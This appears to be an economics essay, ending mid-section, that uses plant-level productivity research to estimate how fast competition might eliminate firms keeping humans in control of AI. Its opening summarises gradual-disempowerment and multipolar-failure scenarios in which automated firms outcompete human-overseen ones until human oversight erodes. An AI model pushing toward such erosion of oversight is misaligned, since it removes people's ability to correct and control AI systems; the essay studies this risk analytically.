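# Productivity gaps between firms and how fast competition removes the laggards

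## The claim to be tested and the measures it needs

Productivity is the output a producer gets from its inputs, and it varies widely among producers of the same thing. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the field, reports that in the average US manufacturing industry a plant near the top of the range makes almost twice as much as a plant near the bottom from the same measured labour, capital and materials. These gaps last for years, though competition ought to narrow them, because customers move to the cheaper or better producer, which grows while its rival shrinks and perhaps closes. Economists call this market selection, and they can now measure how strong it is using detailed records on individual plants and firms.

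The speed of market selection has long mattered to people who study growth and trade, and it now also bears on a claim from AI safety research. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the danger of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as opposed to a sudden takeover by machines. People steer the economy, the state and the culture partly through votes and purchases, and partly because all three need human work and thought to run. If AI supplies the work and thought, both forms of influence weaken, perhaps for good. The version that circulated in January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that a company which insists on strict human oversight of its AI systems would suffer a serious competitive disadvantage and might be unable to compete at all.

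Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, gives an older account that explains more of the mechanism. It describes a scenario in which software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can hand almost their whole job to it. Companies that leave most decisions with people "begin to fall behind", while the nearly automated ones finish work faster, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively. The nearly automated companies trade more and more with each other, until even their boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve human beings.

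Two papers extend the argument to law and economics. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) holds that boards and other human overseers remain essential only as long as people are better than, or at least competitive with, machines at some of the tasks, including monitoring. On that view, the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time". *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate under competitive pressure until both workers and owners are worse off, and cites research finding that effective human oversight gets harder as AI improves.

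"Just a matter of time" could mean five years or fifty. Critch has most of the leading companies' human workers gone within a few years, but that is a detail in a story. *The AI Layoff Trap* uses a model with a single period and identical firms. This suits its purpose of showing that competition can push automation too far, but the model cannot represent a firm that lags behind its rivals for a decade.

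### The steps of the claim

For competition to eliminate the firms that keep humans in control, four things have to be true:

1. Oversight costs something.
2. The cost lowers the firm's profit.
3. Lower profit makes the firm grow more slowly, or close.
4. This happens fast enough to matter.

The oversight cost is the productivity a firm gives up by keeping humans in control of decisions that AI could take alone. It includes the wages of the people who check and approve decisions, and the delay while the AI system waits for them. The cost can be negative, because a reviewer who stops one ruinous contract may save the firm more than a whole department costs. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* grants that human monitors are worth having while they are still good at the job. But the oversight cost probably rises as AI improves, since reviewers then catch fewer mistakes and each delay loses more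 output.

A firm can bear such a cost without losing profit relative to its rivals if some customers pay extra for work that a person has checked, or if a law imposes the same oversight on every firm in the market and so raises costs for all of them. Critch responds to the legal remedy by arguing that countries compete in the same way. In one version of the story, states with strict rules either loosen them or lose economic weight.

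The least controversial step is that weak performance leads to slow growth and closure. Syverson calls the link between productivity and survival one of the most robust findings in the literature, more or less regardless of country, period or industry. But knowing the direction of the effect is of little use without knowing its size. Suppose oversight makes a firm grow one percentage point a year more slowly than its competitors. It will take about 69 years to fall to half its starting size relative to theirs. If the difference is ten points a year, the same decline takes about seven years. Both firms are at a competitive disadvantage, but the owners of the slowly declining one will probably have changed their technology several times before anybody notices. On the seven-year path, owners have little time to adapt, and a legislature would have little time to write a common rule.

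So the claim depends on how quickly competition removes less productive companies. Nobody has decades of data on companies that refused to hand their decisions to AI, but economists do have such data on companies that were 10%, 20% or 50% less productive than their neighbours for other reasons, such as poor management or old equipment, and they know what became of many of them. If productivity lost to oversight hurts a company as much as productivity lost for other reasons, those records show how quickly the harm would follow. That assumption may not hold, because AI could open gaps larger than any in the historical data, but the historical rates are the natural place to begin.

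### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, or sometimes by the number of workers. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, because it leaves out every other input. Two plants with the same technology can differ in output per hour if one has bought more machines because it faces higher wages or cheaper credit.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, deals with this by dividing output by a bundle of all the measured inputs:

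TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. Each exponent, or weight, is the percentage by which output rises when its input alone rises by 1%, so b = 0.25 means that 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output. The example below uses weights of 0.25 for capital, 0.25 for labour and 0.5 for materials, and its quantities are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

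| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Output (Y) | 200 | 100 |
| Capital (K) | 100 | 400 |
| Labour (L) | 100 | 25 |
| Materials (M) | 100 | 100 |
| Labour productivity (Y/L) | 2 | 4 |
| Input bundle | 100 | 100 |
| TFP | 2 | 1 |

Plant B has twice Plant A's output per unit of labour but half its TFP. It uses a quarter of the labour and four times the capital, so its input bundle is the same size as Plant A's, but it produces half the output. Similarly, a company that replaces its middle managers with AI software raises its output per hour at once, whether or not it has become more efficient, because output per hour doesn't count the software as an input. Labour productivity therefore overstates the efficiency of automated firms. TFP is the better measure of how much efficiency is lost to oversight, because it falls both when extra reviewers raise L and when delays lower Y.

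If firms minimise their costs and doubling all inputs doubles output, the weight on each input equals its share of total cost. Researchers can mostly read these shares from the firm's accounts, though capital's share is harder to determine. They can instead estimate the weights statistically from many producers' inputs and outputs. However, productive firms tend to use more of every input, so a regression that ignores this attributes to the inputs some of the output that is due to the firm's efficiency. Syverson thinks the choice of method seldom changes the results, because the differences between producers are much larger than the differences between methods.

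TFP is also a residual, the part of output that the measured inputs do not explain, so it includes the effect of anything the records omit. A plant with unusually skilled workers will look efficient if the data include only their hours.

### Prices, logarithms and percentiles

Most firm records list sales in dollars but not the quantity produced. Researchers usually divide those sales by an industry-wide price index, which removes inflation but not price differences between firms. Productivity measured this way is called revenue productivity. Physical productivity uses units of output instead, such as cubic yards of concrete.

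Two concrete plants might each deliver 1,000 cubic yards from the same inputs, but one has no competitor nearby and charges $120 a yard, while the other charges $100. Their physical productivity is equal, but the isolated plant's revenue productivity is 20% higher. Prices can also hide a real gap, because efficient producers tend to charge less. Syverson notes that physical productivity therefore varies even more between producers than revenue productivity does.

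Neither physical nor revenue productivity is clearly the right measure for the question about oversight. If customers pay a premium for human-checked work, the firm's physical productivity falls while its revenue productivity may hold steady, and a firm pays its bills out of revenue. Syverson points out more generally that studies linking survival to revenue productivity have really found selection on profitability, which reflects demand for a firm's particular product as well as its efficiency.

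Economists usually state productivity gaps in log points, where one log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm. For small gaps, a log point is close to one percent. If oversight cut Plant A's output from 200 to 180, TFP would fall from 2 to 1.8, a loss of 10% or 10.5 log points. The two scales diverge for large gaps, and 69 log points is a factor of two. Log points are useful because, unlike percentages, they can be added. A firm 20 log points behind a rival that is itself 30 behind the leader is 50 behind the leader.

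To produce the official American figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024), working jointly with the Census Bureau, divides each plant's price-adjusted revenue by its inputs, takes the natural log and subtracts the industry average. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* then gives the log gap between the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles for each industry and year. Raising e to the power of that gap gives the 90-10 ratio, which is the productivity of the 90th-percentile plant divided by that of the 10th. Syverson's "almost twice as much" is a ratio of this kind, 1.92 to 1, calculated from an average gap of 65 log points.

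Two details of these data affect what a ratio means. The unit is usually the plant, or in retail the shop, and a firm may own many of them, so a firm can survive when one of its plants closes. The industries are also broader than the phrase "same industry" suggests. The manufacturing figures sort all plants from 1987 to 2021 into 86 groups, and the beverage group includes bottled water and ice as well as beer, wine and spirits. Some of the measured gap in that group must reflect differences between products such as ice and whisky. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector* (2025) introduced similar figures for shops.

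### How a costly practice disappears

Suppose Plants A and B make up the whole industry and each uses half of the industry's inputs. If A's TFP is 2 and B's is 1, the industry's average TFP is 1.5. This average can rise to 1.6 in several ways.

Plant A might win business from Plant B until A uses 60% of the inputs and B uses 40%, which raises average productivity even though neither plant has improved. This is reallocation, the movement of workers, capital or sales between firms. Or Plant B might close, and a newcomer with TFP of 1.2 might take its half of the industry. Economists call the closure "exit", and the exit rate is the share of firms or plants that close in a stated period. Net entry is the gain from new firms replacing those that close. Finally, Plant B might stay open at its old size and raise its own TFP from 1 to 1.2.

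If Plant B is less productive because people there sign off on every decision, the practice becomes less common in the industry whether the firm closes, shrinks, or survives and drops it. Critch says explicitly that the route doesn't change the outcome. Automated banks may replace the human-run ones, or the human-run banks may automate themselves, and people lose control of the money either way. The route does make a great deal of difference to the timing, because a board can abolish a sign-off procedure at its next meeting, while building a competitor and taking away a rival's customers takes years.

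American iron ore mining shows how quickly surviving firms can drop costly work rules. High transport costs had long protected the mines of northern Minnesota from foreign ore, but by 1980 Brazilian ore had become cheap enough to match their delivered prices around the Great Lakes. The American mines had strict rules about which worker could do which task. Syverson, summarising a study by Schmitz, describes how new contracts loosened those rules and let managers move people between jobs and cut surplus staff. Output had stood at about two tons per worker-hour for decades but reached four by 1985. The mines stayed competitive even as Brazilian prices kept falling, so a researcher who looked only for closures would have missed most of competition's effect there.

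This evidence comes from one industry under a sudden threat, and the figures are for labour productivity, which can rise for reasons other than efficiency. Firms also do not always react so quickly. Changing how a company works disrupts it for a while, and Syverson cites a model by Holmes, Levine and Schmitz in which a producer with little competition delays the change because the output lost during the disruption would have earned a high profit margin.

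Economists have mostly measured firms closing and shrinking. Census records show sales, employment and closures but rarely how managers run their firms, so Bloom and Van Reenen had to telephone plant managers at more than 700 companies and score each company on 18 practices. The rates of exit and reallocation in the census data therefore cover only two of the three routes. Even if those rates were very low, a practice could still disappear quickly because managers are free to drop it.

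## Theory of how competition shrinks and removes weaker firms

In the simplest model of competition, all firms make the same product, buyers know every price, and doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output at any scale. If one firm can make a cubic yard of concrete for $100 and another needs $110, the first can charge $109, take every customer and serve them all at the same unit cost. Productivity gaps cannot last in such a market because only the most efficient firms sell anything. Syverson points out that it is unclear what would limit a firm's size in this model.

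Real industries contain plants half as productive as others, so something must stop the best firms from taking the whole market. One possible explanation is decreasing returns. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a firm's unit costs rise as it expands. Suppose output equals productivity times labour to the power k, where k is less than 1, and each firm hires until the revenue from one more worker would just cover the wage. A firm that is r times as productive as its rival then becomes r^(1/(1−k)) times as large. With k at 0.8, a 10% productivity advantage makes a firm 61% larger. With k at 0.95, it makes the firm nearly seven times as large. As k approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit and the best firm takes the whole market, as in the simplest model.

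A weaker firm may also keep customers because they prefer its version of the product. Transport costs can have the same effect even when the products are physically identical. If hauling concrete costs $1 a yard per mile, the $110-a-yard plant keeps every customer who is more than ten miles closer to it than to the $100-a-yard plant.

Sunk entry costs, which a firm pays to get started and cannot recover, protect existing firms from newcomers. A newcomer might be able to run a plant for $95 a yard but need another $20 a yard to pay for building it. It would stay out as long as the price was below $115, while an old plant with running costs of $110 a yard would make money at any price above $110.

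All of these can let a weaker firm survive indefinitely, usually at a smaller size. Adjustment costs only delay its decline. An efficient firm needs time to build, hire and train, and expanding quickly costs more, so winning its rivals' customers takes years.

### Firms that learn how good they are

Jovanovic (1982), in *Selection and the Evolution of Industry*, explains that people open weak firms because they do not know in advance how efficient their firms will be. Each year's results reflect both the firm's underlying efficiency, which owners cannot observe directly, and luck. Owners revise their estimate of that efficiency every year, expand when the estimate rises, cut back when it falls, and close when they expect to do better by using their time and money elsewhere.

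Owners revise their estimate of their firm's efficiency less as the firm ages. If underlying efficiency varies between firms as much as luck varies from year to year, and both follow a normal distribution, the first year's result gets a weight of one half in the estimate, but the ninth year's gets only a tenth. Young firms therefore often grow, shrink or fail, while old firms mostly change little. This fits the pattern Jovanovic set out to explain, that small firms grow faster than large ones but also fail more often. Many small firms are young, and those with poor results close, so the survivors are the ones that had good results and expanded. In this account, Jovanovic writes, firms differ in size "because some discover that they are more efficient than others".

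A weak firm can last for years in this model because its owners can reasonably blame bad luck. The same would be true of a firm that keeps humans in control of its AI systems. Suppose oversight lowers its productivity by 5 log points, while luck moves its results by about 20 log points in a typical year. Even after averaging sixteen years of results, the typical error would be 5 log points, as large as the effect. Owners who compare only their own totals with the industry's might never notice the loss. They could find it much sooner by looking at what the human reviewers do.

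In Jovanovic's model, this kind of selection stops in the long run. Once the surviving firms have learned how efficient they are, none has a reason to leave, and no new firms enter.

### The exit threshold

Real industries never settle down like this. *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (Hopenhayn 1992) notes that over 40% of American manufacturing firms disappeared within five years and new ones took their place. Hopenhayn's model therefore lets a firm's productivity keep changing. High productivity this year makes high productivity next year more likely, but random shocks raise or lower it. All firms make an identical product and take its price as given, and decreasing returns limit their size.

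Every firm that stays open pays a fixed cost each year, which can include what its managers would earn elsewhere. Without that cost nobody would ever close, since a very weak firm could simply produce very little. The value of a firm with productivity a is:

V(a) = π(a) + β × max{0, E[V(a′) | a]}

Here π(a) is this year's profit, β is the discount factor, a′ is next year's productivity, and E[V(a′) | a] is the firm's expected value next year given its current productivity. The owners close the firm when that expected value is negative. Because this value rises with a, firms close if their productivity is below a single exit threshold.

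The threshold for closing can lie below the point where a firm breaks even. Suppose a struggling firm will lose $10 million next year unless it recovers, in which case it will be worth $60 million. If the chance of recovery is one in five, staying open is worth 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 10 = $4 million, ignoring discounting. If the chance is one in ten, staying open loses $3 million on average, and the owners should close. A firm that closes must pay the entry cost again to return, so owners will accept some losses to stay in the market.

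New firms pay the entry cost before they learn their starting productivity. They keep arriving until the expected value of entering equals its cost, and their arrival sets the price of the product. If entry becomes more expensive, fewer firms enter, the price rises and the productivity threshold for staying in the market falls, so weaker firms last longer. Shanker and Stachurski (2026), in *Firm Entry and Exit with Unbounded Productivity*, prove in a more general version of the model that a lower price raises this threshold. They also measure productivity relative to a common trend, so a firm that refuses a new technology can be as efficient as it was ten years ago and still fall below the threshold because other firms have improved.

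A fixed cost that falls on every firm can raise or lower the threshold. Hopenhayn proves that a higher fixed cost raises it for one common form of the profit function. But in a numerical counterexample, raising the fixed cost tenfold lowers the threshold by about 40%. Only one entrant in ten earns a profit in that example, so the price has to more than double before anyone will enter, and the higher price keeps firms open that would otherwise have closed. A law that made every firm pay for the same oversight department would impose this kind of cost, so it would not necessarily drive out the weaker firms.

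Firms in Hopenhayn's model differ only in productivity, so the least productive are also the least profitable. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) also let firms differ in demand for their products and in input prices. They score each firm by how much more or less buyers will pay for its version of the product than for other versions, minus its cost per unit. Firms below a cutoff score do not survive. If human oversight raises a firm's cost per unit, its score is unchanged when buyers will pay an equal premium for human-checked work. Productivity still affects survival, but Foster and colleagues estimate that differences in demand affect it more.

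The assumption that every firm can sell any amount at the going price also causes a problem when very large firms are common. In many countries, the number of firms above a given size roughly halves when that size doubles, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Shanker and Stachurski show that when very large firms are at least this common, the industry in Hopenhayn's model has no stable long-run state. It does have one if each firm sells its own variety and customers want only a limited amount of it.

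### What raises the threshold

Melitz (2003), in *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity*, also gives each firm its own variety, but does so to study what happens to weak firms when a country opens to trade. Founders pay an entry cost, learn their firm's productivity, which never changes, and then either close at once or produce.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers switch between varieties. A firm that is r times as productive as another has r^(σ−1) times its sales revenue. If σ is 4, a firm with twice its rival's productivity has eight times its sales. Every firm charges the same percentage markup, which leaves 1/σ of its sales to cover the fixed cost. If σ is 4 and the fixed cost is 10, a firm needs sales of 40 to break even, and the threshold is the productivity that yields those sales.

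Trade opens foreign markets only to firms productive enough to pay the fixed cost of exporting, which includes finding buyers and meeting foreign standards. These firms expand, and the prospect of export profits attracts more founders. Both groups need workers, so they bid up real wages, and the weakest firms can no longer cover their costs.

A firm with productivity 5% above the old threshold has sales of 46.3, measured in multiples of the wage. It keeps 11.6 after production costs and earns a profit of 1.6 after a fixed cost of 10. If trade raises the threshold by 10%, the firm's home sales fall by a quarter, to 34.8. It then keeps only 8.7 after production costs, which does not cover the fixed cost, so it closes. Somewhat more productive firms stay open without exporting but lose both sales and profit. Some exporters gain sales but lose profit because of the extra fixed cost of exporting,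 and only the most productive exporters gain both. Researchers have since tested such predictions against actual trade reforms.

In Melitz's model, all the pressure that closes weak firms comes through the labour market. Foreign rivals do not drive them out by undercutting them, because the demand each firm faces does not become more sensitive to price when more rivals arrive. Melitz warns that the model therefore leaves out import competition, which may matter a great deal in practice.

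Growing automated rivals could put similar pressure on a firm that keeps humans in control, even without taking any of its customers directly, if they bid up engineers' pay or the price of computing power. But if automated firms hire fewer people for ordinary work, wages may fall, which would help a competitor that still employs many reviewers.

Melitz's model compares the industry before trade with the industry after it has fully adjusted, so it does not show how many years the adjustment takes. It also assumes that every firm above the threshold is equally likely to close in any later year, whatever its productivity. Melitz made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, but it means the model cannot show how much sooner a weak firm closes than a strong one.

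### Why there are always laggards

An industry full of weak firms can still be competitive. In Hopenhayn's model, new shocks create laggards to replace those that leave, so the industry as a whole can stay exactly the same from year to year while individual firms rise, decline and close.

A simpler version with two kinds of firm shows that industries with the same productivity gaps can remove weak firms at different speeds. Suppose 5% of strong firms become weak each year, and 20% of weak firms close and are replaced by strong newcomers. The industry settles when a fifth of its firms are weak, because the number of firms becoming weak then equals the number of weak firms closing. If instead only 1% of strong firms become weak each year and only 4% of weak firms close, a fifth of the firms are again weak. The productivity gaps in any single year are the same in both industries, but a weak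 firm lasts 5 years on average in the first and 25 in the second.

Moderate shocks can produce wide gaps. Suppose each firm keeps 80% of its productivity lead or lag from one year to the next and also receives a random shock, typically about 15 log points. Even if no firm ever closes, the standard deviation of productivity stops growing at 25 log points. If the distribution is bell-shaped, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 64 log points, almost the same as the American manufacturing average that Syverson reports.

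So we can infer little about the speed of selection from the width of the gaps. Random shocks keep producing unlucky firms, but human oversight is a deliberate practice that does not arise by chance. If nobody founds new firms with human oversight and no existing firm adopts it, its market share can recover only through the growth of the firms that already have it.

### The share equation

A model with two types of firm, weaker and stronger, can convert a difference in growth rates into a length of time. Let W be the weaker type's total sales and S the stronger type's. W grows at rate g and S at the faster rate g + d. Both rates are continuously compounded, so d is in log points a year. The weaker type's market share is s = W/(W + S).

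The share itself changes at an uneven pace, but the odds, s/(1 − s), are simply W/S. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log odds, also called the logit:

logit(s) = ln[s/(1 − s)] = ln W − ln S

Each year ln W rises by g and ln S rises by g + d, so the log odds fall by d. The growth of the whole market cancels out. The time it takes the weaker type to go from share s0 to share s1 is therefore:

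t = [logit(s0) − logit(s1)] / d

Suppose firms that keep humans in control start with 90% of a market and grow 5% a year more slowly than their automated rivals. Their share takes 88 years to fall to 10%, because the log odds must fall from ln 9 to −ln 9, a drop of 4.39, and they fall by 0.05 a year. Doubling the gap in growth rates halves the time.

The decline would be hard to see at first. The weaker type's market share, s, falls by about d × s × (1 − s) each year, which is less than half a percentage point when the share is 90% and 1.25 points when it is 50%. The decline then slows again, and the share takes another 48 years to fall from 10% to 1%.

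Because W and S are totals for each type, d includes closures and new firms as well as the growth of survivors. It does not include firms that change type. If firms with 5% of the human-controlled sales handed their decisions to AI each year, that alone would lower the human-controlled share by about 4.5 points in the first year, ten times the loss from slower growth.

The equation also assumes that d stays constant, which is harsher than some of the theory behind it. With σ at 4, Melitz's formula implies that a firm 10% less productive than its rival ends up with 27% lower sales, then stays at that size if it is above the threshold. If the adjustment takes two years, d averages 16% a year. If it takes twenty years, d averages 1.6%. In both cases d then falls to zero. The decline continues only if it has an ongoing cause, such as an oversight cost that grows as AI improves, or a steady supply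 of new firms that all choose automation. When d varies, the yearly values have to add up to the required fall in the log odds.

The size of d depends on how large the productivity gap is and how much faster firms grow for each unit of advantage. Economists have to measure both because none of these models determines d.

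## Census data on the size and persistence of productivity gaps

The usual starting figure for the size of productivity gaps comes from the 1977 US manufacturing census. Syverson (2003), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, sorted about 200,000 plants into 443 four-digit industries, named for the length of their code in the government's classification. These industries are narrow; manufactured ice, for example, has its own. The census covered roughly 300,000 plants, but Syverson dropped the smallest third, which typically had fewer than five employees, because most of their input figures were estimates.

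The average 90-10 gap of 65 log points in TFP, or 1.92 to 1, comes from data on these plants. The standard deviation of the gap across industries was 17 log points, so the ratio was about 2.3 in an industry one standard deviation above the average and 1.6 in an industry one standard deviation below it.

The figure also depends on the weights given to the inputs. Syverson got 65 log points by giving every plant in an industry the same weights. Using each plant's own cost shares raised the average gap to 99 log points, or 2.7 to 1. Plant-specific weights allow for real differences in technology, but they also add errors from each plant's accounts, so the lower figure is more cautious. Labour productivity gaps were much wider, at about 4 to 1 for value added (sales minus materials and energy) per hour.

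Even the cautious estimate of the gap is large compared with the output a plant might plausibly lose to oversight. If productivity in an industry follows a bell curve with a 90-10 gap of 65 log points, a median plant that loses 10% of its output to oversight falls only to about the 34th percentile. A 20% loss takes it to about the 19th, and a 50% loss puts it behind almost every other plant.

### Newer American figures

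*Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes the official statistics that now track these gaps. The average gaps it reports for 1997 to 2016 are wider than those Syverson reported.

| Average gap within an industry | Syverson, 1977 | Cunningham and colleagues, 1997–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP, 90th against 10th percentile | 65 log points (1.9 to 1) | 108 log points (2.9 to 1) |
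| TFP, 75th against 25th percentile | 29 log points (1.3 to 1) | 52 log points (1.7 to 1) |
| Output per hour, 90th against 10th percentile | 139 log points (4.0 to 1) | 177 log points (5.9 to 1) |

Much of the difference between the columns probably comes from differences in method. The newer statistics use 86 broad industries instead of 443 narrow ones. They also give full weight to very small plants, and small plants vary more than large ones. The labour figures use value added in 1977 and total output in the later period.

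Trends are safer to measure within one series. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, the average TFP gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles rose from 46 log points (a ratio of 1.6) in 1987 to 53 (a ratio of 1.7) in 2021, the latest year available. When larger plants are given more weight, the gap grows only from 46 to 49 log points, so most of the widening was among smaller plants.

Cunningham and colleagues find that the plant at the 99th percentile was on average 87 log points ahead of the one at the 90th, making it 2.4 times as productive. This gap grew by about 40 log points between 1997 and 2016, while the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles grew by about 10. The 10th-percentile plant was only 30 log points ahead of the 1st, and that gap showed no upward trend. Closures of very weak plants could explain this short lower tail, but so could other factors.

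A manufacturer could keep pace with the middle of its industry and still fall further behind the leaders. In retail, by contrast, *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* finds that between 1987 and 2017 the least productive stores fell further behind those in the middle.

In Cunningham and colleagues' data, size, age and location each explain less than 2% of the variation in productivity within industries on their own. Two plants of the same age and size in the same state can differ in productivity almost as much as any two plants in the industry.

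### The best firms and the rest in other countries

The OECD finds gaps of a similar size. *Labour productivity patterns across firm sizes*, a chapter of its 2026 productivity compendium, reports that the most productive tenth of firms produce about seven times as much value added per worker as the least productive tenth in the same industry and country, on average across 15 countries. *The great dispersion in energy productivity between firms* (De Lyon and Dechezleprêtre, 2025) finds a ratio of five to one between the 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile firms in nine countries. Neither figure is a TFP gap, so both include differences in how much equipment each worker has. In China and India, TFP gaps reach about five to one.

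Large firms are more productive on average. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026), the compendium's opening chapter, reports that firms with fewer than 250 workers sold 65% as much per worker as larger firms in 2024, and that the gap had widened since 2013 in 20 of 32 countries. But about 95% of the variation in productivity within an industry is between firms of similar size. The bottom quarter of firms with 250 or more workers are less productive than the median firm with 20 to 49. Many unproductive firms have therefore grown large, or stayed large after becoming unproductive, which would be hard to explain if customers moved quickly to the most efficient producer.

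### When the usual measures mislead

*Measuring productivity dispersion* (Yang, Heinrich and colleagues, 2019) argues that economists often measure these gaps badly. Data on value added per worker in about 9 million European firms from 2006 to 2015 show heavy tails, meaning that extreme firms are far more common than a bell curve would allow. The distribution that fits the data best has infinite variance, so the standard deviation of a sample, though finite, grows with the number of firms in it (N), roughly in proportion to N^0.27. A sample ten times as large has a standard deviation nearly twice as large, even if nothing about the firms has changed.

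Percentile gaps mostly avoid this problem, because adding a few extreme firms barely moves the 90th percentile. But the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles can change when the distribution becomes more lopsided, even if its underlying spread stays the same.

Taking logarithms can reverse the trend in a productivity gap, because the gap in logs depends on the ratio between firms. Suppose two firms produce €40,000 and €20,000 per worker, and later €33,000 and €15,000. The gap in euros has shrunk from 20,000 to 18,000, but the ratio has risen from 2 to 2.2. Yang and colleagues find that in Europe's five largest economies, the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles widened in logs and narrowed in euros. They therefore dispute earlier studies that reported growing gaps.

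Logs are the better scale for the question about oversight, since the cost is naturally a percentage of output. But they have a serious drawback with value-added data. About 5% of the firms in the European sample had negative value added, because their losses exceeded their wage bill, and a negative number has no logarithm. A study in logs has to leave out these firms, which are presumably among the closest to failing. The problem is largely absent from the American TFP figures because they are calculated from total output.

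The bell-curve percentiles given above for a plant with an oversight cost are only approximate for the same reason. A 10% loss still leaves a plant well inside the normal range whatever the exact shape of the distribution, because the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles is several times the size of that loss.

### Where customers can switch easily

Some industries have wide gaps year after year. Cunningham and colleagues find that about three-quarters of the industries in the fifth with the widest TFP gaps in a given year were also in that group the year before. Syverson explains differences in gaps between industries by arguing that weak producers survive more easily where customers have trouble switching to a rival.

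To test this, Syverson compared the 443 industries on several obstacles to switching. TFP gaps were wider in industries whose products had a low value per pound, which makes them expensive to ship relative to their price. The same was true of industries with more varied products and those that advertised more, which may build brand loyalty. Gaps were also wider where setting up a plant cost more, as the theory of sunk entry costs predicts. Contrary to Melitz's model, they were somewhat wider in industries with more imports.

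The three obstacles to switching together explain only about 12% of the variation in TFP gaps between industries. If one industry's product is worth five times as much per pound as another's, its gap would be only about 6% narrower. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a less efficient plant has a reason to make its product different from its rivals'.

Syverson's study of ready-mixed concrete is more convincing because it compares local markets within one industry. Concrete is costly to haul and must be used soon after mixing, so builders can only buy from nearby plants. Where plants and construction work are close together, builders have more plants to choose from. Syverson found narrower productivity gaps and higher average productivity in these denser markets. A Becker Friedman Institute (2017) summary of a lecture by Syverson reports that the denser markets had systematically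 fewer inefficient producers.

The weak plants missing from dense markets may have closed, never opened, or been forced to improve. Syverson emphasizes closure in his theory, but allows that plants facing tougher competition also have more reason to invest in efficiency. In all three cases, a costly practice is harder to sustain where customers have alternatives nearby. Work delivered over the internet has almost no transport costs, so its market resembles a dense market for concrete in that respect, although contracts, habit and trust can still keep customers from switching.

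### How long a gap lasts

The figures so far are snapshots, and a snapshot cannot distinguish a plant that is always inefficient from one that had a bad year. To find out how long gaps last, economists follow the same plants over time and estimate an equation of this form:

next year's gap = ρ × this year's gap + a random shock

A plant's productivity gap is its distance from its industry's average productivity in log points, and ρ (rho) is the share of that gap that typically remains a year later. Syverson's survey puts ρ at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. One of the studies behind that range, *The Dynamics of Plant-Level Productivity in U.S. Manufacturing* (2006), covers 1976 to 1999 and calls the persistence of plant-level shocks "surprisingly low".

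After n years, the expected gap is ρ^n times the original one. The half-life, the time it takes for half the gap to disappear, is therefore:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln ρ

A productivity gap halves in 1.4 years if ρ, the share of the gap that remains after one year, is 0.6, and in 3.1 years if it is 0.8. Even at the higher value, a plant 60 log points behind its industry's average should be only about 20 behind after five years and 6 after ten.

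Yet some plants can still be at the bottom a decade later. The half-life describes the average plant, and a plant that recovers from one shock can suffer another. Plants may also differ in lasting ways that the equation does not allow for. Suppose 70% of the variation in productivity comes from permanent differences, such as a bad location or a poor layout, and the other 30% is luck that changes completely every year. A researcher who fitted the equation to these plants would find a ρ of 0.7 and infer a half-life of about two years, even though the permanent part of each gap never fades.

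The two models differ in how many plants from the least productive fifth they predict would be in that fifth again later. The percentages below are calculated from the models, not from census counts. They assume a bell curve and ignore closures.

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gap fades, ρ = 0.6 | 50% | 23% | 20% |
| Every gap fades, ρ = 0.8 | 65% | 34% | 24% |
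| Permanent differences plus yearly luck, estimated ρ = 0.7 | 56% | 56% | 56% |

By chance alone, 20% of the plants that start in the bottom fifth would be there in a later year. If every gap fades, a plant's starting position is almost no help in predicting its position ten years later. If plants have permanent differences in productivity, more than half of the original laggards are in the bottom fifth in any later year. The two models predict similar results after one year, so a yearly coefficient cannot show which is closer to the truth. Finding out would require counting how many of the same plants are in the bottom fifth five or ten years later.

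According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, low-productivity businesses are likely to stay that way unless they shut down, which many do. Plants that close drop out of the data, so the weak plants still there ten years later include a disproportionate number that recovered. Measuring persistence only among survivors therefore understates how lasting the weakness was in the original group.

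The half-life mostly describes how fast gaps close inside plants that stay open, as bad luck passes or managers fix what was wrong, rather than the speed of market selection. A rule that a person must approve every decision is more like the permanent differences in the second model. If the rule lowers productivity by 10 log points this year, it will lower it by at least that much next year unless the firm changes the rule or finds a more efficient way to follow it. A firm with such a rule cannot expect its disadvantage to halve in three years, but these coefficients do not imply that competition will remove the firm in that time.

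If a plant overstates its capital one year and corrects the figure the next, its measured productivity jumps even though nothing in the plant has changed. Such errors make productivity gaps look wider and shorter-lived than they are.

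## Audits and experiments that test whether the gaps are real

TFP is a residual, so it includes any mistakes in measuring output or inputs. If mistakes account for most of the gap between the best and worst plants, many apparently weak plants are not really weak, and we can learn little about the strength of competition from their survival.

Price differences distort measured productivity, but removing them widens the gaps, because physical productivity varies more than revenue productivity. The other possible distortions are blank or wrong survey answers, differences between workers, and assets missing from company accounts.

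### Blank answers

Many plants skip questions on the census form. *Imputation in U.S. Manufacturing Data and Its Implications for Productivity Dispersion* (White, Reiter and Petrin, 2016) found that the Census Bureau had filled in at least one of the figures needed to calculate TFP for 79% of plants in 2002 and 73% in 2007. The Bureau filled in materials costs most often, at 42% of the figures. These percentages already exclude the smallest plants.

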